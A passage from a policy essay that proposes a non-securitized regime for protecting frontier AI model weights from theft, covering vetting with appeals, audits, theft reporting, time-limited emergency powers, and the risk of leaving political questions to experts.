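| Conduct-based vetting with an appeal | Named enemy, closed decision | Some labs vet by access; US clearances allow appeals but ask about foreign ties |
| Statutory powers with reasons, appeal and expiry | Suspended rule, closed decision, no end date | In part in the EU, which gives reasons and appeals |
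| Limited state help under ordinary oversight | Suspended rule | Public technical warnings do; a full scheme for labs does not |

A legislature could require, in one sentence, that the developer be able to stop a hundred skilled people with a year and $10 million from copying the weights. RAND classes such attackers as OC4, but the law would not need to use that label. A regulator would decide which models are dangerous enough to need this protection and publish its reasons. Officials had no agreed thresholds of this kind in June, according to a critic cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*.

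Auditors would then have to check whether a lab meets the standard. The law should specify what they may see. RUSI points out that the European Code of Practice calls for labs to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. Attack tests alone would not be enough. Suppose a team that matches the standard would steal a decoy file three times in ten. The lab would still pass three independent tests in a row about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Auditors therefore need to examine the system's design as well as try to break it. They should publish an overall result but keep the details confidential.

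Labs would report every theft or serious attempted theft of weights to the regulator, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The regulator would publish yearly totals so that people could check claims of constant foreign theft against them. Staff need to feel safe reporting mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule would encourage an engineer who had clicked on a phishing email to report it within the hour.

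Vetting would be strictest for the few people able to copy weights, and the lab could not reject them for their nationality. It would tell those who failed why and give them a hearing. Reviewers would still ask about foreign contacts, so this change would remove one sign of securitization, a named enemy, only if someone outside the security team checked whether reviewers were using those questions to exclude one group.

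Governments would keep the power to act fast. Suppose Congress had allowed the Commerce Department to suspend a model immediately for 14 days, provided it gave the company written reasons within two days and defended the order before a judge within seven. An order issued on 12 June 2026 would then have lapsed on 26 June unless the judge extended it. The judge could examine secret evidence in private while a lawyer with a security clearance argued the company's side, as British courts allow in some national security cases. Current US export law gives companies much less protection, because it exempts these decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies.

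The power itself should also expire unless Congress renews it. Expiry dates rarely end a power. Congress renewed the NSA's authority to collect foreigners' messages from American companies in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but the agency's supporters had to defend it each time, and critics won some changes.

State help is the hardest element to keep ordinary. NSA staff could test a lab's defences under a written agreement that lists the systems they may enter and forbids them to use employees' records for anything else. An inspector general could check that they comply. But Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, would probably still count this as exceptional. For liberal democracies, her definition covers new laws and emergency powers that are permissible only because of the threat. It also covers the use of a state's existing security apparatus on issues it has not dealt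 with before, which could well include an intelligence agency testing a private company's computers. Putting a civilian regulator in charge would reduce this problem but not remove it.

With all six elements in place, a minister could still tell the public that the nation's survival depends on a lab's weights, and in a democracy nobody should stop her. The regime would only ensure that such a claim does not suspend anyone's right to a hearing.

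### Would anyone pay for it?

Calm language may fail to attract money and attention. A proposal for audits and reporting deadlines, for example, is unlikely to get much news coverage. Wæver, who is wary of the security label, quotes Buzan on its "enormous power" to mobilize people, and *Progressive and regressive securitisation* reports that some scholars see a benefit in securitization because it can put new items on the political agenda.

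But companies can spend heavily on a danger even when no enemy is behind it. In the late 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits and were likely to fail when 1999 became 2000. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem. Some commentators predicted disaster, but most of the work was dull checking of old software, which regulators and auditors pressed companies to finish. That problem had a fixed deadline, whereas no one knows when a thief will take a frontier model. A law could create deadlines by setting dates for reaching SL3 and SL4. Its sponsors might still need to raise alarm to get it passed, but they could focus on what a stolen model can do instead of on a country.

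### Politics hidden in routine

Experts could also take over the regime and settle political questions among themselves, a problem Hansen and Nissenbaum call technification. In a later article, Hansen considers a case for allowing this. If doctors found an affordable cure for a disease that people had feared as a security threat, leaving its management to officials might protect the funding and keep the panic from returning. But she also describes the danger of keeping an issue out of public debate. Communist Yugoslavia suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbs and Croats had committed during the Second World War, which left nationalists with ready material when they revived the subject in the late 1980s.

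The best safeguard is to separate the technical questions from the political ones and give the political ones to people who answer to voters. Engineers can decide how to encrypt weights, but legislators should decide which attackers a lab must stop, who pays, and how much privacy its staff give up. Employee representatives could sit on the body that reviews monitoring, and an auditor could publish figures on who loses access. The Clipper chip shows why outsiders belong in technical discussions too. The NSA designed the system in secret, and a researcher at a telephone company found the flaw. This safeguard is partial, because legislators often defer to experts on subjects they find difficult.

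### If the enemy is real

A foreign intelligence service will keep targeting a lab even if a regulator calls it OC4 instead of naming it. Critics can fairly argue that leaving specific adversaries out of a rule may distract a lab from the people actually trying to break in.

Desecuritizing an issue does not require anyone to deny the threat. During détente both blocs kept their armies and their spies, and Wæver never assumed that the Soviet Union was harmless. Under the regime for labs, an agency could tell a lab's security team in confidence which group was attacking it and how. Prosecutors could charge thieves, and diplomats could protest. The law would not treat everyone from the attackers' country as part of the attack. A security standard based on attackers' capabilities also covers attackers nobody has identified yet, unlike a list of enemies.

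The ordinary procedure might still be too slow, even with a 14-day emergency order, if a state were about to steal a model that could help it kill large numbers of people. Wæver, as quoted by Hansen, accepts that responsible people may sometimes have to securitize to "block the worst". The regime makes such cases rarer, and officials who claim to face one must first show that its ordinary powers are inadequate.

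### After the first big theft

A single disaster could undo years of rule-making. If thieves stole a frontier model and used it to black out a city, few legislators would want to defend an engineer's right of appeal. Hansen warns that nobody can declare a conflict settled for good, because politicians can always bring it back.

Encryption faced such a test after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later, Senator Judd Gregg called for the government to have access to encrypted communications. He dropped the idea within weeks, and the liberal export rules survived. Banks, shops and software companies had come to depend on strong encryption, and that dependence probably protected it more than any argument about liberty. Congress did loosen other limits on the state through the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers and became law 45 days after the attacks.

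Labs would have a similar reason to defend their regime if complying with it protected them from improvised bans. Bourbeau and Vuori suggest that practised ways of absorbing shocks can help "lock in" a non-security view of an issue. A regulator and the labs could rehearse their response to a theft every year, deciding in advance who cuts the connections, who tells the public, and which powers lapse after 14 days. Officials would then have a lawful plan ready in a real crisis, although they might not use it.
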